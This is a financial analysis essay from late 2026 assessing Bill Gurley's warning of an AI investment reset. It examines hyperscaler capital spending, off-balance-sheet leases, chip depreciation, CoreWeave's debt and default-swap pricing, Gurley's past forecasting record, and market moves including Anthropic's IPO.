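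Smaller companies that gave up their independence have often found buyers. In one week around the end of September, Dotan and colleagues reported that the chip maker AMD had agreed to buy World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional environments, for $8.2 billion, and Salesforce to buy Listen Labs for a reported $2 billion. The startup Instinct raised money that same week at a valuation of $10 billion. Elon Musk's lab xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

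Two earlier AI companies fared worse. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a chatbot, but lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Builder.ai, a London company that Microsoft had also backed, promised to make building apps easy. It greatly overstated its sales, and went into insolvency in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash.

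A sale like World Labs' can hide a failure. A startup that can't raise its next round may sell itself to a larger company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the buyer rescued it or outbid other investors. Founders also have little reason to announce that they raised money at a lower valuation. Public lists of failures and falling valuations therefore understate how many startups are in trouble.

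Selling to a company like AMD depends on the same boom. AMD is paying for World Labs entirely with its own shares, which have value partly because investors expect AI companies to keep buying chips. If a reset cut AMD's share price in half, AMD would have to give twice as many shares to pay the same price for the next startup, at a time when more startups would need a buyer.

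## Whether the data-centre builders can keep raising money

The companies that rent computing to the labs pay for buildings and chips up front, then wait years to earn the money back. Hyperscalers spend far more than neoclouds, but the neoclouds rely on loans and are much closer to the trouble Gurley described.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows Fitzgerald's capex figures alongside the latest free cash flow. Amazon's cash flow figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and Microsoft's from *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026).

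| Company | January plan for 2026 | October plan for 2026 | Third-quarter capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | –$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion in the quarter |
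| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | Negative in the quarter |

Amazon's plan compares with capital expenditure of $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" again in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

In late 2025 Gurley could hardly believe that such companies would let their free cash flow fall "near zero". Three of the four have since gone negative. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet did so in the second quarter for the first time in its history. Some of Alphabet's third-quarter shortfall was temporary, since it had to pay a European Commission fine and stock up on the AI chips it has begun selling. But the four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $151 billion to $62 billion in one quarter, and another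 fall of that size would make it negative.

Early in 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' capex would reach 34% of their sales that year, compared with 32% near the dot-com peak. In the third quarter it was 42% for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon combined. It was 49% at Microsoft, 40% at Alphabet and 39% at Amazon, where revenue was $201.9 billion according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). Including Meta would still leave the combined figure above 34%, because Meta would have needed almost $200 billion of sales in the quarter to bring it down that far, about equal to its sales for all of 2025. The full-year figure will be lower than the third quarter's, since the companies spent less in the spring.

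Operating cash flow is a better yardstick for capex than sales, because a dollar of software sales leaves much more cash to invest than a dollar of grocery sales. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, 29% more than the year before, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Its capex was about 125% of that. In the third quarter, capex was 121% of operating cash flow at Alphabet but 68% at Microsoft, counting only the capex that Microsoft paid for in cash.

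So Microsoft still pays its own way, while Amazon and Alphabet now need savings or lenders. Neither is in danger of missing a payment. Jassy told Amazon's investors, "We can fund this plan," and there is little reason to doubt him. His shareholders' patience is less certain. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results and Alphabet's almost 13%, while Microsoft's rose after it reported faster cloud growth and less capex than analysts expected. (Slowing search sales also hurt Alphabet, and a weak holiday forecast hurt Amazon.)

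Oracle is the clearest example of shareholders rewarding restraint. It is the smallest of the five hyperscalers and the most dependent on one customer, OpenAI. On 28 October its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, promised that free cash flow would turn positive in the first half of 2028 and exceed $30 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2029, when capex would fall. She also capped further financing before fiscal 2030 at $20 billion. The shares rose by as much as 13% that day. Oracle can meet its cash-flow targets only if OpenAI pays its bills.

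A reset could start while the hyperscalers still have plenty of cash. If shareholders push down the share prices of the heaviest spenders often enough, a chief executive will eventually cut capex to please them, and the chip makers will lose orders.

### Leases that haven't begun

Capex figures leave out a large part of what the hyperscalers have agreed to pay. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a debt only when the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the tenant discloses it in a note to the accounts.

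Suppose a company signs a lease in 2026 on a data centre that will open in 2028, at $1 billion a year for 15 years. It now owes $15 billion and usually can't back out, but for two years its balance sheet shows no debt for the lease. When the building opens, the company adds the present value of the rent to its debts. At an interest rate of 6%, that is

$1 billion × (1 – 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 = $9.7 billion

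The rule makes sense for an ordinary office, since a tenant doesn't normally owe rent on an unfinished building. It works less well when companies are signing leases much faster than builders can complete the buildings. Moody's estimated in February 2026 that the hyperscalers had about $662 billion of leases that hadn't begun. A later total is available only second-hand, from a forum post by beep@piefed.world that copies figures credited to Bloomberg. It puts American technology companies' data-centre leases at $850 billion after the first quarter, including $197 billion at Microsoft and $183 billion at Meta. According to the post, the total rose by $200 billion in three months, which implies a starting point close to Moody's figure.

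Alphabet's own figures are firmer. At the end of September, it had $152 billion in leases that hadn't begun and similar obligations. It had also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, nearly two years of revenue at its present rate. These purchases are also off the balance sheet because the suppliers haven't delivered yet. In July, Fortune found another $51 billion in backstops for other companies' data centres. Alphabet has to pay under a backstop only if the other company fails to pay.

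Outside investors are putting up most of the money for two Meta data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is contributing 20%, or about $8 billion, and will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. It can leave the Louisiana lease after four years, but has guaranteed the investors part of the building's value if it does. The short lease keeps Meta's recorded debt small, but the guarantee leaves it with much of an owner's risk.

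These commitments bear on Gurley's argument with Mauboussin about whether the big companies "can stop tomorrow". They can stop placing new orders tomorrow, but they must still pay for what they have already ordered. If demand disappointed in 2027, Alphabet would still be receiving equipment it chose in 2026. That supports Gurley's worry about what the shares are worth, and it also means that capex would take time to fall after a company decided to cut spending.

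### How long the chips will last

The hyperscalers' profits have held up much better than their free cash flow, partly because most of the companies spread the cost of their chips over about six years. Burry thinks two or three years would be more accurate.

If a company buys $60 billion of chips and writes them off over six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it writes them off over three years, it records $20 billion a year and then nothing. The total is the same, but a company that keeps buying chips can report higher profits for a long time by choosing the longer period. The table assumes purchases of $60 billion every year.

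| Year | Cost recorded with a six-year life | Cost recorded with a three-year life | Extra profit reported with the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $60 billion | None |

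The difference in annual depreciation disappears by the sixth year if purchases stay steady, but not if they keep growing, as they have so far. Alphabet says that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter, or roughly $33 billion. Depreciating that one quarter's purchases over six years costs it about $5.6 billion a year, while doing so over three years would cost $11.1 billion. Microsoft is at least as exposed, with about three-quarters of its September-quarter capex going on chips and other short-lived equipment, Sterling reports.

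In November 2025, Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the hyperscalers would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that chips it had sold six years earlier were still in full use. In January 2025 one customer, Amazon, cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while another, Meta, lengthened its own to five and a half.

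Every company publishes the useful life it assumes for its chips, and its auditors accept it, so "fraud" is the wrong word. Burry's argument from Nvidia's release schedule is also weak, since a chip doesn't stop earning money when a better one comes out. The H100 still earns enough in rent to make a three-year life look too short. But it has only ever been rented out during a shortage. If rents collapsed in 2028, a company that had written off only half the cost of its 2025 chips would have to write off much of the rest at once.

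A chip's working life affects how much cash a company has, however the company accounts for the chip. A company that wants to keep $60 billion of chips running has to spend $10 billion a year on replacements if the chips last six years, and $20 billion if they last three. For a neocloud, how long the chips last also determines what its lenders' collateral is worth.

### CoreWeave's boxes

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, calls his method of borrowing "the box". CoreWeave puts each fixed-price contract into a separate company, the box, along with the chips and the agreement to use a data centre, and the box borrows the money. The customer pays the box instead of CoreWeave. According to the podcast transcript that 鲍 published, the box pays for the data centre and electricity first, then pays the interest and part of the loan, and passes the rest to CoreWeave.

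Lenders like the arrangement because they have first claim on a large customer's payments. Intrator adds that the boxes are independent, so trouble in one can't spread to the others. That may be true legally, but three customers provide about 75% of CoreWeave's revenue, and if one of them stopped paying, every box holding its contracts would be in trouble at once.

CoreWeave has already pledged its chips as collateral. It also leased nearly all of the 49 data centres it was using in March 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, so it has to pay rent as well as interest. Its income is fixed when it signs customer contracts, so it doesn't benefit from higher chip rents until a contract ends, while higher interest rates increase what it pays on each new loan.

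CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Palihapitiya estimated on the podcast in October that it would have to raise about $35 billion more to carry out the contracts it had signed and replace loans falling due. Some of CoreWeave's debt was then yielding 15%. If it had to pay that rate on all the new borrowing, instead of its average rate of 8.5%, its interest bill would be about $2.3 billion a year higher.

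The loans shrink as the boxes repay them, so the cost over time is lower than that suggests. If CoreWeave repaid a fifth of the $35 billion each year, one extra percentage point of interest would cost it $1.05 billion over five years. Palihapitiya's team thought CoreWeave was about $5 billion from breaking even. He didn't say over what period, but if he meant the life of the contracts, a rise of slightly less than five points would use up that $5 billion, and CoreWeave would start losing money at an interest rate of about 13%.

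If CoreWeave's payback period is two and a half years, as the company says, it can easily bear 15% interest. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reports that management also pointed to a $104 billion backlog to cover the company's debts. But part of that backlog depends on CoreWeave getting the capacity and delivering on time, and the money also has to cover rent, electricity and staff. If those took a third of it, about $69 billion would be left to pay off debts of up to $71 billion, before any interest. CoreWeave would then depend on its chips continuing to earn money after the contracts ran out.

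### What the price of default insurance means

In mid-October, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default cost $9.53 a year. Traders call this insurance a credit default swap and would quote its price as 953 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Palihapitiya said the price implied a 16% chance of default in any year and a 55% chance over five years.

His arithmetic relies on the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. The seller of the insurance would then pay out $60. To break even, the seller needs

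yearly default rate × $60 = $9.53

so the yearly rate is 15.9%. A default can happen at any moment, and the chance of getting through five years without one is e^(–0.159 × 5), or 45%. That leaves a 55% chance of default. (Multiplying five separate yearly chances together gives 58%, which is slightly too high because it treats 15.9% as the chance for a full year. Strictly, that chance is 14.7%.)

The implied chance of default depends heavily on how much lenders would recover. If they got back only 20 cents on the dollar, the same price would imply a 45% chance of default. If they got back 60 cents, it would imply 70%. Nobody knows how much CoreWeave's lenders would recover, because it would probably default when many other owners were trying to sell their chips too.

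Prices like these overstate the real odds of default. If CoreWeave defaults, it will probably be during a wider crash, when money is scarce and the insurance sellers' other investments are losing value, so they charge extra. Investors who own none of the debt also push up the price, because buying the insurance is one of the few simple ways to bet against the whole AI boom.

John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White measured this overstatement in 2005 by comparing bond prices with records of actual defaults. For safe companies, prices implied several times as many defaults as happened, but for the riskiest grades they implied only about a quarter more. If the overstatement for CoreWeave is also about a quarter, its chance of defaulting within five years would be around 47%.

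Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy at 15% by the end of 2027 and 23% by the end of 2028. Over the same periods, the price of the insurance implied a chance of default of about 17% and 29%. Most of the gap between Polymarket's 23% and the insurance's 55% arises because the 55% covers a longer period. The insurance can also pay out on a missed payment that doesn't lead to bankruptcy.

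Palihapitiya expected CoreWeave to sort out its financing within about a month, but the price of insuring its debt rose above 1,140 basis points that same week before easing to about 1,038. Owen (2026) reports these figures in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*, along with an S&P Global analyst's comment that anything above 1,000 was generally a sign of distress. The price reached a record 1,314 on 25 November, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026). By Palihapitiya's method, that implies a 67% chance of default within five years.

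### How quickly lenders changed their minds

By June 2026, lenders were offering lower rates. Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, borrowed $1.59 billion that month at 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave itself sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October, investors wanted about 15% to hold them (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*).

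*What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond passed 16% in early November. The bond pays $9.625 a year on each $100 that CoreWeave borrowed, so its price has to fall to about $77 for a buyer to earn 16%. CoreWeave's payments on the old bond don't change, but anyone it asks for a new loan can see that price. Loans to the boxes should carry a lower rate than 16%, because the boxes' lenders get paid first and CoreWeave's bondholders depend on what is left.

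Global issuance of AI debt by companies fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. Two months can't establish a trend, because a few very large deals can dominate a month's total. But a data-centre executive told the Financial Times in October, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre."

Neoclouds have responded by borrowing for shorter periods. Nebius, one of CoreWeave's main rivals, took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for high-yield bonds, the kind that risky companies issue, waited for the American midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A one-year loan is a cheap way to wait for better conditions, but it is dangerous when used to buy chips that take two and a half years or more to earn back their cost, because the company has to find a new lender before the chips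 have earned enough to repay the old one. CoreWeave's bonds and insurance were both in worse shape three weeks after the elections, which were held on 3 November.

Neoclouds had these problems despite having plenty of customers. Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Neoclouds were growing at record speed but spending far more cash than they earned. A big new contract widens that gap at first, because the neocloud has to buy the chips before the customer pays any rent.

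Gurley's "interlopers" have entered the data-centre business too. Contrary Research found that the small companies moving into it included the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a television production company. Allbirds, which rents out AI chips, illustrates his argument well, but these companies are too small to do much damage if they fail.

### Paying for 2027

The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to raise their capital spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Rising equipment prices account for part of the increase. If prices rose 20%, the 57% increase in spending would buy only 31% more equipment.

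Goldman Sachs has projected that the world will spend more than $7.6 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2031. If that covers the six years from 2026, it averages about $1.3 trillion a year. The nine companies in TrendForce's forecast would exceed that on their own in 2027. For both forecasts to be right, spending would have to level off or fall soon afterwards.

Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion between them in 2027. Their capex and the $62 billion they had left over suggest that their operations brought in roughly $680 billion in cash in the year to September. If that grew by 20%, to about $815 billion, they would be $185 billion short before paying any dividends. Borrowing that much at 5% would cost them about $9 billion a year in interest, and Amazon made three times that in operating profit in the third quarter alone.

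The four largest builders, known as hyperscalers, can pay for another year of rapid growth, and probably for several. CoreWeave and rival neoclouds may not be able to at 15% interest. That affects the hyperscalers too, because they are among the neoclouds' customers. Late deliveries from outside suppliers have already led Microsoft to cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, though it didn't say whether the suppliers were short of money. If neoclouds have to build less in 2027, the hyperscalers will have to wait longer for computing or put up more of the money themselves, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are already spending more than they bring in.

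## Timing: Gurley's earlier warnings and the markets since March 2026

The hyperscalers can probably afford several more years of building, so the reset Gurley predicted could be a long way off. He has been early before, warning repeatedly between 2014 and 2016 that startups were raising and spending too much money, years before the crash came in 2022.

### What an undated warning is worth

Whether selling on a warning pays off depends mostly on when the crash comes. Suppose an index stands at 100, rises 20% a year and then falls 40%. If it falls after two years, it drops from 144 to 86, so someone who sold at 100 can buy back for less. If it falls after three years, it drops from 173 to 104, and selling has gained nothing. If it falls after five years, it drops from 249 to 149, and the seller has to pay about 50% more than the sale price to buy back.

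Ignoring dividends and interest, a crash rewards the seller only if it comes within

T = ln(1 ÷ (1 – d)) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years, where d is the size of the fall and g is the yearly growth before it. In this example T is 2.8 years. If the index grew by only 10% a year, T would be 5.4 years. So an early warning costs most in a strong boom, which is when people tend to give one. The seller also has to buy back near the bottom, and few people manage that.

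Founders can more easily use a warning without a date. A startup that keeps three years of cash has to sell more of its shares early, but it is protected whenever funding becomes scarce. Much of Gurley's advice in the 2010s was for founders. In March 2015 he told them to have a backup plan for reaching profitability quickly, Fortune reported.

### The warnings of 2014 to 2016

*What the top venture capitalists say about the tech bubble* (Griffith, 2015) traces Gurley's warnings over about a year. In 2014 Gurley said that startups were taking on too much risk. In February 2015 he wrote that companies were burning cash at huge rates to justify the sums they had raised, and that late-stage investors had "essentially abandoned their traditional risk analysis" because they feared missing out. That August he tweeted that investors might soon care more about profits than growth.

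Gurley set a deadline for only one of these forecasts, which he made in March 2015 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. "I do think you'll see some dead unicorns this year," he said, referring to startups valued at more than $1 billion. He thought this was a "risk bubble" rather than a technology bubble.

Hardly any unicorns failed in 2015. Gilt Groupe, an online fashion retailer once worth about $1 billion, sold itself for $250 million in January 2016. The blood-testing company Theranos came under suspicion in October 2015 but lasted until 2018. Meanwhile, the number of unicorns grew from about 80 to more than 900 by the end of 2021.

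At the same event, when asked which companies he wished he had backed, Gurley named two unicorns, Airbnb and Slack. Airbnb was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $20 billion, and even at its lowest point in 2022 its market value was more than $50 billion. Slack's valuation had recently passed $1 billion, and Salesforce bought it in 2021 for about $28 billion. An investor who avoided unicorns because of Gurley's warning would have missed both.

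In April 2016 Gurley published the essay *On the Road to Recap*. "Recap" is short for recapitalization, in which a struggling company raises money on terms that leave its earlier shareholders with much less. He warned that founders who refused to accept a lower valuation would agree to "dirty" terms instead. For example, an investor might pay $100 million for a tenth of a company, which keeps its official valuation at $1 billion, on the condition that the investor gets the first $200 million from any sale. If the company later sells for $300 million, that investor takes two-thirds of the money, and the owners of the other 90% share the rest.

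Venture funding dipped in 2016, but the next year the Japanese company SoftBank launched a technology fund of nearly $100 billion, and the boom continued. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, peaked at 16,057 in November 2021 and fell 36% to 10,213 in December 2022. The table shows what someone who sold the index after each warning would have missed, leaving out dividends.

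| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Time until the peak | Gain missed at the peak | Gain missed at the 2022 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much risk, September 2014 | 4,519 | 7 years 2 months | 255% | 126% |
| "Dead unicorns", March 2015 | 4,872 | 6 years 8 months | 230% | 110% |
| *On the Road to Recap*, April 2016 | 4,946 | 5 years 7 months | 225% | 106% |

An investor who sold in March 2015 and bought back at the lowest point of the crash would still have paid more than twice the price they sold at. The index grew by almost 20% a year from March 2015 to its peak, so a 36% fall would have had to come within about two and a half years of the sale for the investor to buy back for less.

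The Nasdaq is an imperfect test of Gurley's warnings because he was worried about private startups, whose shares most people can't buy or sell. He also doesn't seem to have meant the warnings as advice to sell everything, since Benchmark kept most of its Uber shares until Uber went public in 2019.

Gurley was right about how the boom would end. In 2015 he linked the easy money to low interest rates. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4%, and funding fell sharply. The valuation of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, fell to $6.7 billion that year, down from $45.6 billion. But Gurley had not foreseen how much more money would arrive before the boom ended. He could be making the same mistake about AI, since stock-market investors have only just begun to buy shares in the labs.

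In 2015 Gurley also raised a worry much like the present one about cloud companies. He said a significant part of Facebook's income came from venture-backed startups advertising their apps, so a funding shortage would hurt Facebook too. But Facebook's revenue grew more than sixfold between 2015 and 2021 as other advertisers arrived. New customers could likewise increase revenue at Microsoft or Amazon, though Facebook never depended on any two customers as heavily as Oracle depends on OpenAI.

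### What he said after the crash

In May 2023 Gurley admitted that he had expected the crash to come "five years before it did" (Mathews, 2023, *Benchmark's Bill Gurley predicted the tech bubble would burst*). That five-year gap fits his 2016 essay, but his first warning came more than seven years before the peak.

He had also changed his mind about venture capital cycles. He used to think they rose and fell smoothly, like a sine wave. Now he thought they looked like the teeth of a saw, with investors slowly taking on more risk for years and then losing their nerve all at once. If he is right, there may be little sign of a crash until it starts, which is a good reason not to predict when one will happen.

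Gurley expected the resulting bankruptcies to take several years, and startup closures did rise in 2023 and again in 2024. But the Nasdaq was at about 12,500 when Mathews published these remarks, and it has nearly doubled since. Gurley also noticed that, despite the gloom, everybody wanted to fund AI startups "at any price".

His record therefore gives some reason to trust his account of how booms end, but very little reason to trust his timing. The eventual crash is weaker evidence for him than it looks, because the Nasdaq fell by 30% or more four times between 2000 and 2022, or about once every six years. Anyone who predicts a crash without a date will probably look right within a decade. Gurley's "one day" has no deadline, so it is harder to test than the forecast the venture investor Jim Breyer made in 2015. Breyer gave a 50% chance that the boom would end within one to two years. It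 didn't, which counts mildly against him.

If Gurley is as early about AI as he was about startups, the peak will come between late 2031 and mid-2033. One earlier case is weak evidence, but he also mentioned 2031 to Bilyeu.

### Markets since 16 March

American shares are higher than on the day of the CNBC interview. The table's starting levels come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026* (2026), and its latest levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

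| Index | 16 March 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,699 | 7,297 | +8.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,374 | 24,187 | +8.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 46,946 | 50,761 | +8.1% |

The market's path between those dates was much rougher. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's biggest non-financial companies, went through three corrections (falls of at least 10% from a recent peak) in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026).

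The first began on 27 March, 11 days after the interview. By 30 March the S&P 500 was 5% lower than when Gurley spoke. Investors were worried about the war with Iran and oil at more than $100 a barrel, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026), so Gurley should not get credit for predicting the fall.

The second was a fall in technology shares. The Nasdaq-100 reached a high on 2 June and lost 4.8% on 5 June, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 slides 4.8% as traders dump tech stocks* (2026). By 29 July it was down 11%. It then recovered and set a record of 31,224 on 6 October.

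The third decline is the closest to what Gurley described. After Amazon, Alphabet and Intel reported their results at the end of October, an index of chip makers fell 7.2% in one day and another 3.4% the next trading day, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). By 2 November the Nasdaq-100 was 10.4% below its record. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told MarketWatch that investors had long assumed that "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent", but were now asking whether all the borrowing for data centres would pay off.

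Democrats then won the midterm elections, and Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* that shares linked to data centres fell because investors expected more regulation. Huang also lost his job at Nvidia in a scandal over advanced chips that had ended up in China, but returned as chief executive later the same month.

The worst day was 20 November. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28%, Nvidia 14% and the rival chip maker AMD 13.3%. The Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its record, the usual definition of a bear market. The composite lost 1,261 points (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*) and fell to about 22,600, only 1% above its level on 16 March. Anyone who sold in response to Gurley's warning could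 therefore have bought back eight months later at almost the same price.

Shares soon bounced back. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) said that the S&P 500 was still heading for its worst November since 2008, but the index finished the month down only about 2.6%. On 4 December, news that OpenAI had fallen behind its revenue target set off another drop. CoreWeave's shares were down 12% with an hour of trading left, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, now a big OpenAI investor, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in a single day.

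It is hard to say how much of the autumn selloff reflects doubts about AI spending. On 4 December the S&P 500 dropped by about 1.5%, even though more of its shares rose than fell. That suggests a problem with AI companies in particular rather than with the whole economy. But Nvidia also had its own scandal, and interest rates were rising. On 4 December traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate the following week.

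Corrections do not usually become bear markets. Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE pointed out that only five of the 15 previous corrections since 1983 had done so.

Chinese shares fell much further. Sterling reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had dropped about 40% from its midyear peak by late October, wiping out roughly $480 billion. The CSI300, a broader Chinese index, fell 8.5% in October, its worst month in over a decade. A 40% fall would count as a crash under Greenwood and colleagues' definition. The Nasdaq-100 would have to drop to about 18,700 to match it.

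### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public during the selloff. It priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, which comes to $93.5 billion at $83 each.

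| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83, the offer price |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, highest price | $115.10 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| Week of 23 November, lowest price | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |

The first day's opening and closing prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the table's last two prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

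When the shares first fell below $83 on 24 November, an analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called this "the real price discovery". That seems doubtful, because the shares fell 36% from their high to their low and then rose 44%, all within seven trading days, and Anthropic's business can't have changed nearly that much. The swings may be partly due to the company having sold only about 6% of its shares, so that trading in a small part of Anthropic set the price of all of it.

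The low of $73.85 would still have valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, more than a third above its valuation in May. Anyone who bought at $111.50 had lost money on paper by then, but the episode was closer to the opposite of the markdown Gurley predicted, because a lab he thought might run out of money had found a very large new source of it.

### Has the reset begun?

The reset Gurley predicted would bring lower valuations for AI companies and a cut in AI spending. The table compares the main events since March with both predictions.

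| Event | Lower AI valuations? | Less AI spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in March | Not mainly, since war and oil drove it | No |
| Fall in June and July | Only until October | No |
| STAR 50's fall | Yes, by about 40% | Unclear |
| American selloff since October | Yes for many chip makers, Oracle and CoreWeave | Not at the hyperscalers, though neoclouds are finding it harder to borrow |
| Anthropic's flotation | No | No, it brought in more money to spend |
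| OpenAI's fundraising since September | Yes, from $1.4 trillion sought to $1.25 trillion | Not yet |

Some AI valuations have fallen. Intel, which investors had bid up as an AI chip maker, lost 57% of its value between 22 June and 2 November. By 4 December Oracle's shares were at their lowest for more than three years. But the Nasdaq is still above its March level.

There is much less evidence of a spending cut. In October the four biggest hyperscalers planned to spend more in 2026 than they had planned in January. On the day of the November rout, Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners said the market was going through "an AI repricing" because of slower data-centre building and scarcer funding, and he may turn out to be right about 2027. Gurley predicted that both share prices and spending would fall, so a fall in share prices alone would match only half of his prediction.

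### The advice on software shares

Gurley's one practical recommendation was to buy shares in software companies that investors had become too frightened to own. Investors feared that AI agents would do the work of subscription software, or make new programs so easy to write that customers would stop paying for old ones. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and software shares fell sharply in what some people called the "SaaSpocalypse". Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* put the fall at about 15% in a few weeks and 25% from the past year's high. Software and cybersecurity shares were again among the market's biggest losers on 23 February, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

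Customers hadn't left in large numbers. Bain found that software companies were still keeping around 90% or more of their existing subscription revenue each year. The more immediate danger is that customers will buy less. Most of these companies charge by the "seat", meaning each employee who uses the program. In Bain's example, a customer with 500 seats renews only 450 and gives the remaining work to an AI agent, so the software company loses 10% of that customer's fees.

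A share price can fall sharply without any customers leaving. If a company will earn $10 a share next year, and investors expect earnings to grow by 5% a year forever and want a 9% return, the share is worth $10 ÷ (0.09 – 0.05), or $250. If they lower their growth forecast to 3.7%, it is worth about $189, a quarter less. Investors can't tell from today's renewal rates whether such a small change in their long-term forecast is justified.

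Briefly's *Skeptical of the 'SaaSpocalypse'?* summarizes several reasons Gurley gave for doubting the panic. He recalled that Facebook's shares fell from $42 to about $18 soon after it went public, when investors feared that it couldn't adapt to mobile phones. The shares later rose enormously. He pointed out that Anthropic pays for software from Workday and Salesforce. He said investors who believed in these companies should stop complaining about the prices and start "picking them up off the floor".

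The Facebook example is weak because Gurley chose a company that survived. Smartphones also ruined BlackBerry, whose shares looked cheap for much of their decline. His point about Anthropic is better, since a company with excellent AI programmers could presumably replace the software it buys if that were worthwhile. But it doesn't show how many seats Anthropic will want in five years, or what it will pay for them.

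The returns since 16 March on Salesforce, ServiceNow or IGV, a fund that holds a broad range of software shares, only partly test Gurley's advice, because he told investors to settle on a price first. Suppose a share cost $200 in March and an investor decided to pay no more than $150. If it fell to $150 in May and recovered to $180 by December, she made 20%, while someone who bought in March lost 10%. If it never fell below $160, she bought nothing and neither made nor lost money. Returns since March can show whether the panic had gone too far by that date, but Gurley hadn't said that it had.

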